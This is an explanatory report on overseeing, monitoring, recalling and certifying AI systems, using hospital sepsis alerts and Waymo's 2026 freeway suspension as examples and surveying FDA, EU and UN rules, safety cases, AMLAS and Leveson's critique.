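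Helpful designs tend to protect the person's own judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University tested several in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to ask or wait for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion with a simple explanation, although they still followed many. They also liked these designs least, which makes it hard to persuade a busy ward to adopt them. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the article has no equivalent for medicine.

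Another approach uses AI to decide which cases people should examine most closely. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI rated the risk in each mammogram, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Results published in January 2026 cover cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary screening group, enough to show that screening with AI was no worse by this measure.

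MASAI is much stronger evidence than the experiments with invented cases, because it followed real patients. It tested one AI product with fairly experienced radiologists in one country. It compared two complete workflows, so it does not show what the radiologists did when the AI was wrong, only that such errors did not cancel the benefit.

### When an override does the harm

An override replaces the system's decision with a person's, so it helps only if, when the two disagree, the person is right more often or about more serious matters. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor corrects 30 of them but also overturns 5 percent of the 950 right answers, or about 48, so the total rises from 50 errors to 68. The override might still be worthwhile for sepsis if the doctor's errors mostly lead to unneeded antibiotics and the model errors the doctor corrected were missed infections.

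In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 106 experiments and also found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. As models improve, a reviewer who once corrected more errors than they caused may start to cause more than they correct, so a hospital needs to keep checking whether its reviewers still improve results.

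In a car, a wrong override can kill within a second. The introduction to UN Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system at any time, but a later clause allows the car to reduce or suppress any input that it detects would cause an imminent collision. For example, a driver startled awake by a vibrating seat might jerk the wheel towards a lorry, and the car could then block the turn. But the car may misjudge the situation and block a swerve that would have saved someone. The United Nations requires the car to record each time it reduces or suppresses an input, which helps investigators find such errors afterwards but does not protect the people in the car at the time.

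Orders to stop can also do harm if they cover too much. Sending a remote termination order to one faulty taxi protects its passengers, but sending it to a thousand moving taxis could block a city, whether the order came from a worried manager or an attacker with access to the control centre. Similarly, a night manager might switch off a sepsis alert for the whole hospital because one ward is getting too many false alarms. The vendor could instead let any nurse silence the alert for one patient for four hours, allow only a senior doctor to switch it off for a ward, and make it come back on automatically unless someone renews the order.

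## Repair, monitoring and safe withdrawal from use

If a nurse silences a mistaken sepsis alert for one patient, the software can still make the same mistake on the next ward. Someone has to notice that separate errors share a cause, then change the system or take it out of use. Approval before release cannot replace this work, because it covers only one version of the software under the conditions in which engineers tested it. Hospitals later change their laboratory methods, cities dig up roads, and manufacturers update the software.

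| Action | Meaning | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| In-service monitoring | Collecting and analysing data on how a system performs after release | None: it runs from release to retirement |
| Suspension | Stopping all or part of the use for a time | A credible sign of serious danger, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Repair | Changing the system so that a fault does not recur | A known cause |
| Recall | A formal action to correct or remove units already in use | A safety defect or a breach of the rules |
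| Decommissioning | Ending the use permanently | A fault that nobody can practicably repair, loss of support, or a better replacement |

In the United States, a recall can consist of a software update, without the product going back to its maker. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its taxis because some that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the corrected software when Waymo filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The EU's AI Act defines a recall more narrowly, as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, so a software patch alone would not count.

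### Noticing that an alert has got worse

Suppose a sepsis alert caught 90 percent of cases when a hospital bought it, and its sensitivity has since fallen to 80 percent. To find out, the hospital counts how many true cases the alert caught. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, meaning that it concludes the alert has got worse when it has not. It also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of this size, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of true cases it needs is

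n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. If 2 percent of patients have sepsis, 69 cases come from about 3,450 patients. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would need three and a half months to see that many, and in that time the weakened alert would miss about seven more patients than the original. Detecting a fall to 85 percent would take about 250 cases.

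Testing more often also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the hospital ran a fresh test every month, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an unchanged alert would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least one test in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A running tally avoids this. The hospital adds six points for each missed case and subtracts one for each case caught, never going below zero, and investigates when the tally reaches 26. A miss counts for more because it is twice as likely at 80 percent sensitivity as at 90, whereas a catch is only slightly less likely. The tally takes about 560 cases on average to reach 26 if the alert has not changed, and about 50 if its sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent.

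The hospital can also watch for drift, a gradual distribution shift, without waiting for any diagnosis by tracking the share of missing laboratory results, the average of each reading and the share of patients flagged. If the alert normally flags 25 of 250 patients a week and one week flags 38, the jump is nearly three standard deviations and worth investigating at once, though the cause may be harmless, such as a wave of influenza. A model can also lose accuracy while its inputs and alert rate look normal, so these measures help a hospital decide when to examine actual cases but cannot replace that examination.

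### Treatment that hides the outcome

Examining cases is difficult because a useful alert changes what goes into the records. For example, suppose 100 patients would all develop sepsis without intervention. The alert flags 80 of them, and early antibiotics stop 30 of those from becoming ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records then contain 70 cases, 50 of them flagged, so the alert's sensitivity appears to be 71 percent instead of 80.

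The records count the 30 patients who benefited most as false alarms. An analyst could wrongly report drift, and a vendor that retrained the model on these records would train it to classify such patients as safe. Recorded sensitivity can also be too high, because the feedback loop can make false alarms look like real cases.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alert from some patients at random and record their outcomes. Few hospitals could justify that for patients with high scores, but it is easier to defend for patients near the alert threshold, where nobody knows whether an alert does more good than harm.

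Clinicians can instead review a sample of records without knowing whether the alert went off, using only what was known before treatment began. The sample has to include patients whom the alert never flagged, or the review won't find the cases it missed. With 80 percent sensitivity, 90 percent specificity and sepsis in 2 percent of patients, reviewers would read about 220 unflagged records to find one missed case. A hospital can reduce this work by reviewing more of the patients who later went to intensive care or died, as long as it corrects its estimates for oversampling them.

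### Updates and incident reports for vehicles

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs software updates to vehicles, whether a garage installs them or they arrive over the air. An authority approves each vehicle type and certifies the manufacturer's software update management system, which is its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. Under the UN's cybersecurity regulation, an authority likewise approves both the company and each vehicle type.

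Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects anything covered by the type approval. A new colour for the taxi's passenger screen would not, but new software for detecting pedestrians probably would, and the manufacturer would then have to go back to the authority before installing it. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links a car's software to its approval under a particular UN regulation, so an inspector can check whether the car has an approved version.

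The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules make it likely that the right software reaches the right car intact, but they do much less to establish whether a retrained model drives better than the old one.

Once UN Regulation 185 is in force, manufacturers of driverless cars will have to monitor their fleets in service and report to the authority, promptly on serious occurrences and periodically on the overall record. The details are not yet settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed changes to the monitoring and reporting provisions at the October 2026 meeting in Sydney.

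The Commission also presented indicators for tracking road safety. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for the estimated time to collision. Those data came from human drivers, who often crash by following too closely. A driverless car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still drive into a lane occupied by road workers, so useful indicators for a driverless taxi fleet would also need to count traffic violations.

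In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS researchers comparing Waymo with human drivers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. Better reporting forms would fix that, but they would not capture dangerous events that end without a crash. Waymo's most serious regulatory setback of 2026 began with such events.

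### Waymo's freeway suspension of November 2026

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later.

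The problem returned about fourteen weeks later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one of the most widely seen events, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions.

On 11 November 2026, without waiting for an injury, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, describing their repeated entry into active construction zones as "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. According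 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the second time that year that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo then filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other concerned closed lanes and still had no final fix at the end of November. Waymo kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

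The June repair may have covered the closures seen in spring but not other layouts of cones and signs. A later release may also have weakened it. Or the repair may have worked quite well, and the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn. An outsider would need the freeway mileage for both periods to test this last explanation. Waymo's strong crash record doesn't show which explanation is right, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and none of these events was a crash.

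The DMV was right to act on that record. People on foot in a closed lane have almost no protection from a car at freeway speed, and a repair made after thirteen earlier entries had not ended the problem. The restriction was also limited to the roads where the fault occurred.

The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but there is no published figure for what would be enough. If, for example, the old software wrongly entered one in every 200 closed lanes it came across, the company would need about 600 encounters without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the new software does better, and about 6,000 to show that its error rate is less than a tenth of the old one. Test drivers and simulation can supply many of these encounters, provided the closures are as untidy as real ones.

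Taking cars off certain roads is the quickest remedy available, because it needs no new software. In April, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove in. That same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it.

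Such a restriction depends on predicting where the hazard will be, and floodwater still disabled a Waymo car in the Bay Area in November. The restriction can also shift risk to city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, if passengers spend longer there because they can no longer take the freeway. A company that counts only freeway incidents would miss any resulting harm.

### Changing a medical device without a new review

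In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule could keep an outdated version of a model that needs regular retraining in use for months. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

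The plan describes each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its expected benefits and risks. The plan for a sepsis alert might let the vendor retrain the model once a year on recent records of adults on general wards, with the same inputs and purpose. The vendor could release the new version only if, on separate test data, it caught at least 80 percent of cases and stayed under a fixed false-alarm rate in every age group. Otherwise the old version would remain in use.

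Extending the alert to children would fall outside that plan. Normal pulse and breathing rates differ by age, and a new group of patients changes what the device is for, so the vendor would have to apply again.

The passing mark protects patients only if the vendor cannot keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. If a version that is too weak has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the vendor tests ten such versions on independent samples, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require a fresh test set for the version finally chosen. A score of 30 may correspond to a different risk after retraining, so a hospital that set its own alert threshold has to check it again.

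The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In January 2025 it published a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle. The draft is marked "not for implementation at this time", and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list of lower-priority documents. Until the FDA issues that version, the draft is not settled policy, but companies can use it to see what reviewers are likely to ask for.

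The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the original assessment.

### What recalls and incident reports reveal

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices, about 6 percent, to 182 recalls. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This is consistent with the researchers' concern that many devices reach the market without clinical testing, although companies that monitor new products closely will also find faults sooner.

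In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports of harm and malfunction for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, most of them about a handful of products. That is an average of little more than one report per device over as much as fourteen years, so the reports are unlikely to cover everything that went wrong.

Incident reporting works better for a pump that breaks down than for a model that slowly gets worse. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with certain malfunctions, while reports from individual doctors are mostly voluntary. If an alert misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of an infection, and nobody has a reason to file a report unless someone checks the model's score. EU device law gives manufacturers 15 days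 to report a serious incident in most cases and 10 days after a death, but those deadlines also start only when the manufacturer learns of the incident.

A large rise in reports can be hard to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving a navigation system for sinus surgery after its maker added AI, compared with eight before. The reports were unconfirmed, and the product's current owner denied any causal link. Readers cannot convert the counts into rates without knowing how many operations used the system in each period. The counts are still a good reason to investigate the device, although they are a poor basis for comparing it with others.

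### Switching a system off for good

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert has drifted so far that its vendor no longer recommends it. Without the alert, staff would catch 60 of every 100 sepsis cases in time, and the alert still catches half of the other 40. If the hospital removes it overnight, 20 more of every 100 patients with sepsis will go without early treatment.

The hospital can withdraw the alert more safely if staff take over its task first. It could introduce a checklist of pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure at fixed hours, and keep the alert running while nurses get used to the checklist. Because nurses' skills may have faded, the hospital should test them on simulated cases before relying on their checks. It can then switch the alert off one ward at a time, starting where staffing is best, and turn it back on if late treatments increase. Finally, it removes the empty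 score box from the screen and stores the logs for any later investigation.

This gradual approach would be wrong for an alert that did active harm, for example by showing one patient's score under another's name. The hospital should switch off such an alert at once and bring in extra staff to check patients by hand. It can only do so if it has planned ahead, so it should write the plan before anyone comes to depend on the alert.

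When a manufacturer closes, its customers may be unable to choose when to stop using its devices. Second Sight, a US company, sold retinal implants that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. It stopped producing its Argus II implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the implant and that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Although these were not AI devices, an implant with a learned model would need the same parts, as well as someone able to retrain the model.

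The effect of a vendor's closure on a hospital alert depends largely on where the software runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, it stops when the vendor stops paying for them. If it runs in the hospital, it keeps producing scores without security patches or checks for drift, and staff cannot tell from the screen that the vendor has gone. The second case is probably more dangerous because it is easier to overlook.

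A buyer can ask for protection in the contract, such as a minimum notice period, a copy of the patient data in a usable format, and an escrow agreement under which an independent party holds the model and its documentation. Escrow is of limited help to a small hospital, which still needs engineers who can run the model and might take on a manufacturer's legal duties if it changes the model. The AI Act requires EU countries to arrange for authorities to keep access to a bankrupt provider's documentation, which helps investigators but does not keep the system working.

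### Whether fast updates invalidate the evidence

Waymo took 13 days to install its June repair on every driverless car in its fleet. A traditional recall, in which owners bring their cars to a garage, can take years and still miss some cars. Because updates are so fast, the software on the road is rarely the version that built up the safety record.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what has changed. Nearly all of it applies if engineers lower the maximum speed on one street, but if they retrain the pedestrian detector, they have to repeat every test that depends on detecting pedestrians. The hardest case is end-to-end driving, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan raised such systems at the Sydney meeting because their inner workings are difficult to inspect and their behaviour is difficult to reproduce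 after an accident. Engineers probably cannot confine a repair to one part of such a model, so each retraining puts all the earlier results in some doubt.

A company may answer that the evidence supports its process for making updates, whichever version is running. The Netherlands proposed this approach in October 2026 for an AI management system, in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. An authority would examine how a manufacturer handles data, testing, changes and monitoring, and the manufacturer would then not need a new approval for each model update.

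A good update process is worth having, but even a long record without serious faults does not rule out a substantial risk. If 60 updates in a row have introduced no serious new fault, the risk of one in the next update could still be as high as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With an update every two weeks, a 5 percent risk each time would mean a 74 percent chance of at least one serious fault within a year (1 − 0.95²⁶). An authority that stopped approving updates would therefore need fast reports from the road and the power to stop a release.

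Staged release reduces the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first. Waymo's fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 550,000 a day, so 1 percent of the fleet drives about 5,500 miles a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles, the company would have to test an update on that 1 percent for almost eight weeks. Across the whole fleet, the same fault would appear five or six times a day.

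Eight weeks is too long to wait if the update repairs a dangerous fault. The company can immediately restrict where the cars may drive, since this adds no new driving behaviour, and test the permanent repair properly while the restriction is in place. It can also enlarge the trial as confidence grows, since a tenth of the fleet would cover the same distance in under six days. But adding cars does not test the update in conditions that are absent during the trial. An update that passed its trial in July could still encounter snow for the first time after it has been installed in every car.

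## Safety cases: showing that the requirements are met

A trial of new taxi software in July is evidence of how the cars drive in July. The company can rely on it in January only if it has reasons to, for example because the update changed nothing that affects braking on ice. A safety case puts such reasons in writing. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has four parts:

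- A **claim** is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi stops safely if its lidar fails".
- The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones.
- The **evidence** consists of test results, analyses and operating records.
- The **assumptions** are what the argument takes for granted.

Companies neglect the argument more often than any other part of a safety case. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023), writing about low-speed automated vehicles, describes the argument as an explanation of why the evidence is complete enough to support the claim. Without this explanation, an assessor receives thousands of pages of test reports and has to guess what they show together.

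### A safety case for a failed sensor

Suppose a company claims that if the taxi's lidar fails anywhere in its approved district, the taxi will reach a safe stop without unreasonable risk to anyone. The company might support this with three smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi notices the failure within 0.2 seconds | Engineers cut or froze the lidar signal 500 times, and the taxi noticed every time | Real lidars fail by going silent or freezing |
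| Cameras and radar detect people well enough to drive at 30 km/h for two minutes | Tests by day and night with the lidar switched off | Whatever disabled the lidar has not affected the cameras |
| The taxi can leave the traffic lane within two minutes | Simulated failures at 20,000 points on the district's map | The stopping places on the map are free |

A reviewer should look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a lorry could splash mud over the lidar and a camera together. A lidar with a dirty window may lose only its most distant readings, without going silent or freezing. Delivery vans may occupy the stopping places every weekday morning. When the reviewer finds a defeater, the company has to add evidence, change the car or weaken the claim.

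Even if a taxi detects a lidar failure in all 500 of 500 tests, its chance of missing one could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If each taxi's lidar fails once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 3,000 taxis driving ten hours a day has three failures a day. At that rate, one failure could go undetected about every eight weeks. The safety case should state this figure and explain why it is acceptable, or the engineers should run more tests.

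### A safety case for the sepsis alert

A hospital might claim that using the alert on its general wards gets more adults with sepsis treated in time and leaves no group of patients worse off.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert flags enough cases early enough, in every group | A trial on the hospital's own patients, with the scores hidden from staff | Vendor and hospital |
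| Nurses see the alerts and act on them | Response times from the log | Hospital |
| Staff know when the alert has stopped working | Planned outages on each ward | Hospital, using the vendor's warning screen |
| Patients without an alert still get their usual checks | Observation charts from before and after the alert arrived | Hospital |

The taxi's argument is almost entirely about equipment, but this one is mostly about people the vendor does not employ, so the vendor cannot make the whole case. England's health service has required two safety cases for health software for years, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that uses it. HORIBA MIRA proposes the same division for vehicles, with a system safety case from the manufacturer and a deployment safety case from the operator.

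Dividing the safety case between the vendor and the hospital can introduce mistakes. The vendor may assume that nurses respond within 30 minutes, while the hospital assumes that alerts come early enough to allow an hour. An assessor can catch this mismatch by checking that every assumption in one document appears as a supported claim in the other.

In the United States, the FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014, but not for medical AI in general. A device maker's risk management file under ISO 14971 holds much of the same evidence as a safety case, but usually does not connect it in one overall argument.

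### What the UN texts require

The UN's two 2026 texts on automated driving, Regulation 185 and GTR 26, centre the assessment on the safety case. An approval authority reviews the safety case under the Regulation, while a country may designate another assessor under the GTR, as Inside Global Tech explains. Both texts also require a safety management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and training a company uses to manage safety from design to retirement. According to Sidley, this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

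An auditor could trace how the company handled one real lidar failure. The records should show when an engineer first saw it, who decided whether the fleet could keep driving, and whether anyone added the failure to the test programme. Without such records, even an excellent manual does not show that the company follows its safety management system.

Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and road tests. A simulator can repeat a lidar failure thousands of times with different traffic, but the results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. In June 2026 the drafters added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to a proposal recorded by UNECE.

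In the EU's 2022 Regulation, the European Commission lists five properties to check when assessing a simulation's credibility: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the car and its operating conditions. If a simulation includes chance, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. An assessor can then replay a simulated collision and look for its cause.

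Suppose that simulated and real stopping distances differ by up to half a metre. In 10,000 simulated emergency stops, the taxi hits the obstacle twice and stops less than half a metre short of it eight times. The manufacturer should count ten failures, because the simulator is not accurate enough to rule out collisions in those eight near misses. A comparison made on dry asphalt also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for stops on wet leaves.

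GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in UN Regulation 185 that lack a provision for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Two authorities could therefore examine different things in the same car. A workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October, but the group drafting amendments has until January 2029 to deliver them.

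### UL 4600 and the York methods

A regulator can require a safety case without explaining how to write one. Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, mainly driverless cars, that was first published in the United States in 2020. It has long lists of hazards, pitfalls and topics that a safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a design.

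According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, UL 4600 covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture. ISO 5083 focuses on designing and testing the driving system, so a company can use UL 4600 to organise the safety argument and ISO 5083 to produce much of the evidence.

Neither document goes as deeply into a single learned model as AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would:

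1. Define what the detector does in the car and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the car's safety requirements into measurable ones for the model, such as detecting a person at 40 metres in enough successive pictures for the car to brake.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way they trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not seen.
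6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it runs in the car.

Each stage of AMLAS has a template for its part of the argument. An assessor who doubts the detector's performance at dusk can trace the claim back to the requirement for dusk and the pictures that represent it. The acceptable number of missed pedestrians has to come from the safety requirements for the whole car, not from AMLAS.

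SACE, a companion method to AMLAS, covers the complete autonomous system and its surroundings. The University of York provides argument patterns that engineers fill in for their own system. The AMLAS argument for each learned model fits inside the SACE argument.

In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London and York examined the AI Clinician, a research model that suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous situations with clinical experts and checked hospital records for each. The model recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then retrained the model with penalties for hazardous suggestions, which made it safer by this measure without reducing its overall performance.

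An assessor can learn more from this than from an average score, because each hazard becomes a claim that someone can test. But the study used past records, so no patient received the recommended doses. It also cannot reveal a hazard the experts did not think of.

### Fixed tests or written arguments

A fixed test needs much less interpretation than a safety case. If every car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour has to stop for a child-sized dummy, anyone with the dummy and a track can repeat the test, compare two makers' cars and prove that one has failed. A small company knows what it has to achieve, and an assessor does not need to understand the software.

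Manufacturers can also design for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran a passenger-side version of its driver-side front-corner crash test on seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in the original. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger's side. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. Volkswagen went further and fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A learned driving model could become specialised in a published test without anyone intending to cheat, because engineers keep the versions that score best.

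An authority can make it harder to tune a car to the test by varying the test. If a car fails in 10 percent of the possible variations, 30 chosen at random have a 96 percent chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in one variation in 1,000, the chance is only 3 percent. Varying the test therefore works well against tuning but will usually miss rare failures.

A manufacturer can use a safety case to explain why its design prevents rare events, and to cover a type of car that test designers did not anticipate. But the manufacturer also chooses the claims and evidence, and usually understands the system far better than the assessor does. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that safety cases without independent evaluation could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

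### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a deeper objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest engineers too. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause an accident, because they are then more likely to find a flaw.

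Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the writers had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They missed the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a hot pipe, and left about 40 percent of the hazards they did identify unresolved.

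Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one and that Haddon-Cave recommended better safety cases, not their abolition. This is fair, but if competent organisations can so easily produce bad safety cases, the method needs safeguards against that. Supporters also reply that bias affects tests too, since somebody has to choose them. A written argument at least lets an outsider see the choice and dispute it.

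Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby answered the objection more directly in 2020 by proposing that safety case writers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This brings Leveson's search for failure into the safety case. It works only if the people searching have enough time, independence and skill, and do not lose their jobs when what they find delays a launch.

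An authority could also estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers examine the same safety case separately. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so it is reasonable to guess that the second reviewer's 10 are half of all the flaws. The total would then be about 20, of which the two have found 16. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to find and miss the same flaws. The authority could also plant errors in a practice safety case and count how many its assessors catch.

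### How the EU combines the two methods

The EU's 2022 Regulation requires a manufacturer to pass minimum tests and justify its safety argument. The manufacturer must show that the car does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so an excellent record on straight roads cannot make up for dangerous left turns. The authority uses sampling to check whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the company built the car that the documents describe.

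The authority can simulate a fault in any individual component, such as the lidar, and watch how the car responds. It can choose the speed, the obstacle and the curve of the road, which makes the tests harder to prepare for. The minimum tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres an hour and a cyclist at 15, if the car's operating conditions include those situations. Another test checks for excessive caution by requiring that the car not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for a manhole cover or a small branch. Simulation can extend the physical tests but not replace them.

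The tests should also confirm that the car does not block its lane by stopping too often. A tester with one car could check this and still miss the failure in San Francisco, where hundreds of cars stopped for the same reason. To foresee that failure, someone would have had to question the assumption that remote assistants would always be available. The Regulation calls on manufacturers to analyse problems with remote operators and lost connections, so an assessor had grounds to raise the point.

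The safety management system needs its own certificate, valid for at most three years. The authority can withdraw the certificate if it finds serious failings that the manufacturer does not correct immediately. The manufacturer may keep its confidential analyses on its own premises, but it must open them to inspection and preserve them for ten years after production ends. The manufacturer remains responsible for the car's safety throughout the car's life, even after approval.

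The European Commission requires assessors to be competent in functional safety, in hazards that arise without a fault, and in how both relate to cybersecurity, but its requirements do not mention machine learning. An assessor could meet them and still be unable to tell whether two pedestrian detectors would miss the same pedestrians. Approval authorities could fix this at fairly low cost by adding a machine-learning specialist to each team, if they can find specialists who do not already work for a manufacturer.

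The Regulation does at least list system-theoretic process analysis among the analyses a manufacturer may use. Leveson developed this method to find unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

### Why US standards fit safety cases badly

US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. In 1972 a federal appeals court applied this requirement strictly in a case Chrysler brought over airbags. The government had specified the crash-test dummy so loosely that two dummies could meet the specification and still give different results. The court ruled that a test is objective only if it gives identical results under identical conditions, and sent that part of the standard back to the government.

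A safety case would have trouble meeting that condition, because two competent assessors can read the same argument about a failed lidar and disagree about whether 500 tests are enough. NHTSA could probably require a company to have a safety case with specified sections, since anyone can check whether a section is present. A rule that the argument must be convincing would be much easier to challenge in court.

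Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what US regulators regard as good evidence. NHTSA plans to include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems in its voluntary guidance. This avoids the legal problem, but companies can ignore the guidance.

Consumer Reports wants independently verified safety cases in addition to enforceable standards. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 percent strongly supported and 20 percent somewhat supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. Such a test suits US law well because NHTSA could specify the dummies, distances and light levels, and any laboratory could repeat it. Cars that failed would stay off the road, and the safety case would cover conditions the test cannot, such as mud on two sensors at once.

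### When one model does all the driving

The argument about the failed lidar depends on dividing the car into parts. This is difficult with an end-to-end system, where a single model does all the driving. There may be no separate detector whose errors engineers can count, and no separate planner to test with a perfect list of obstacles.

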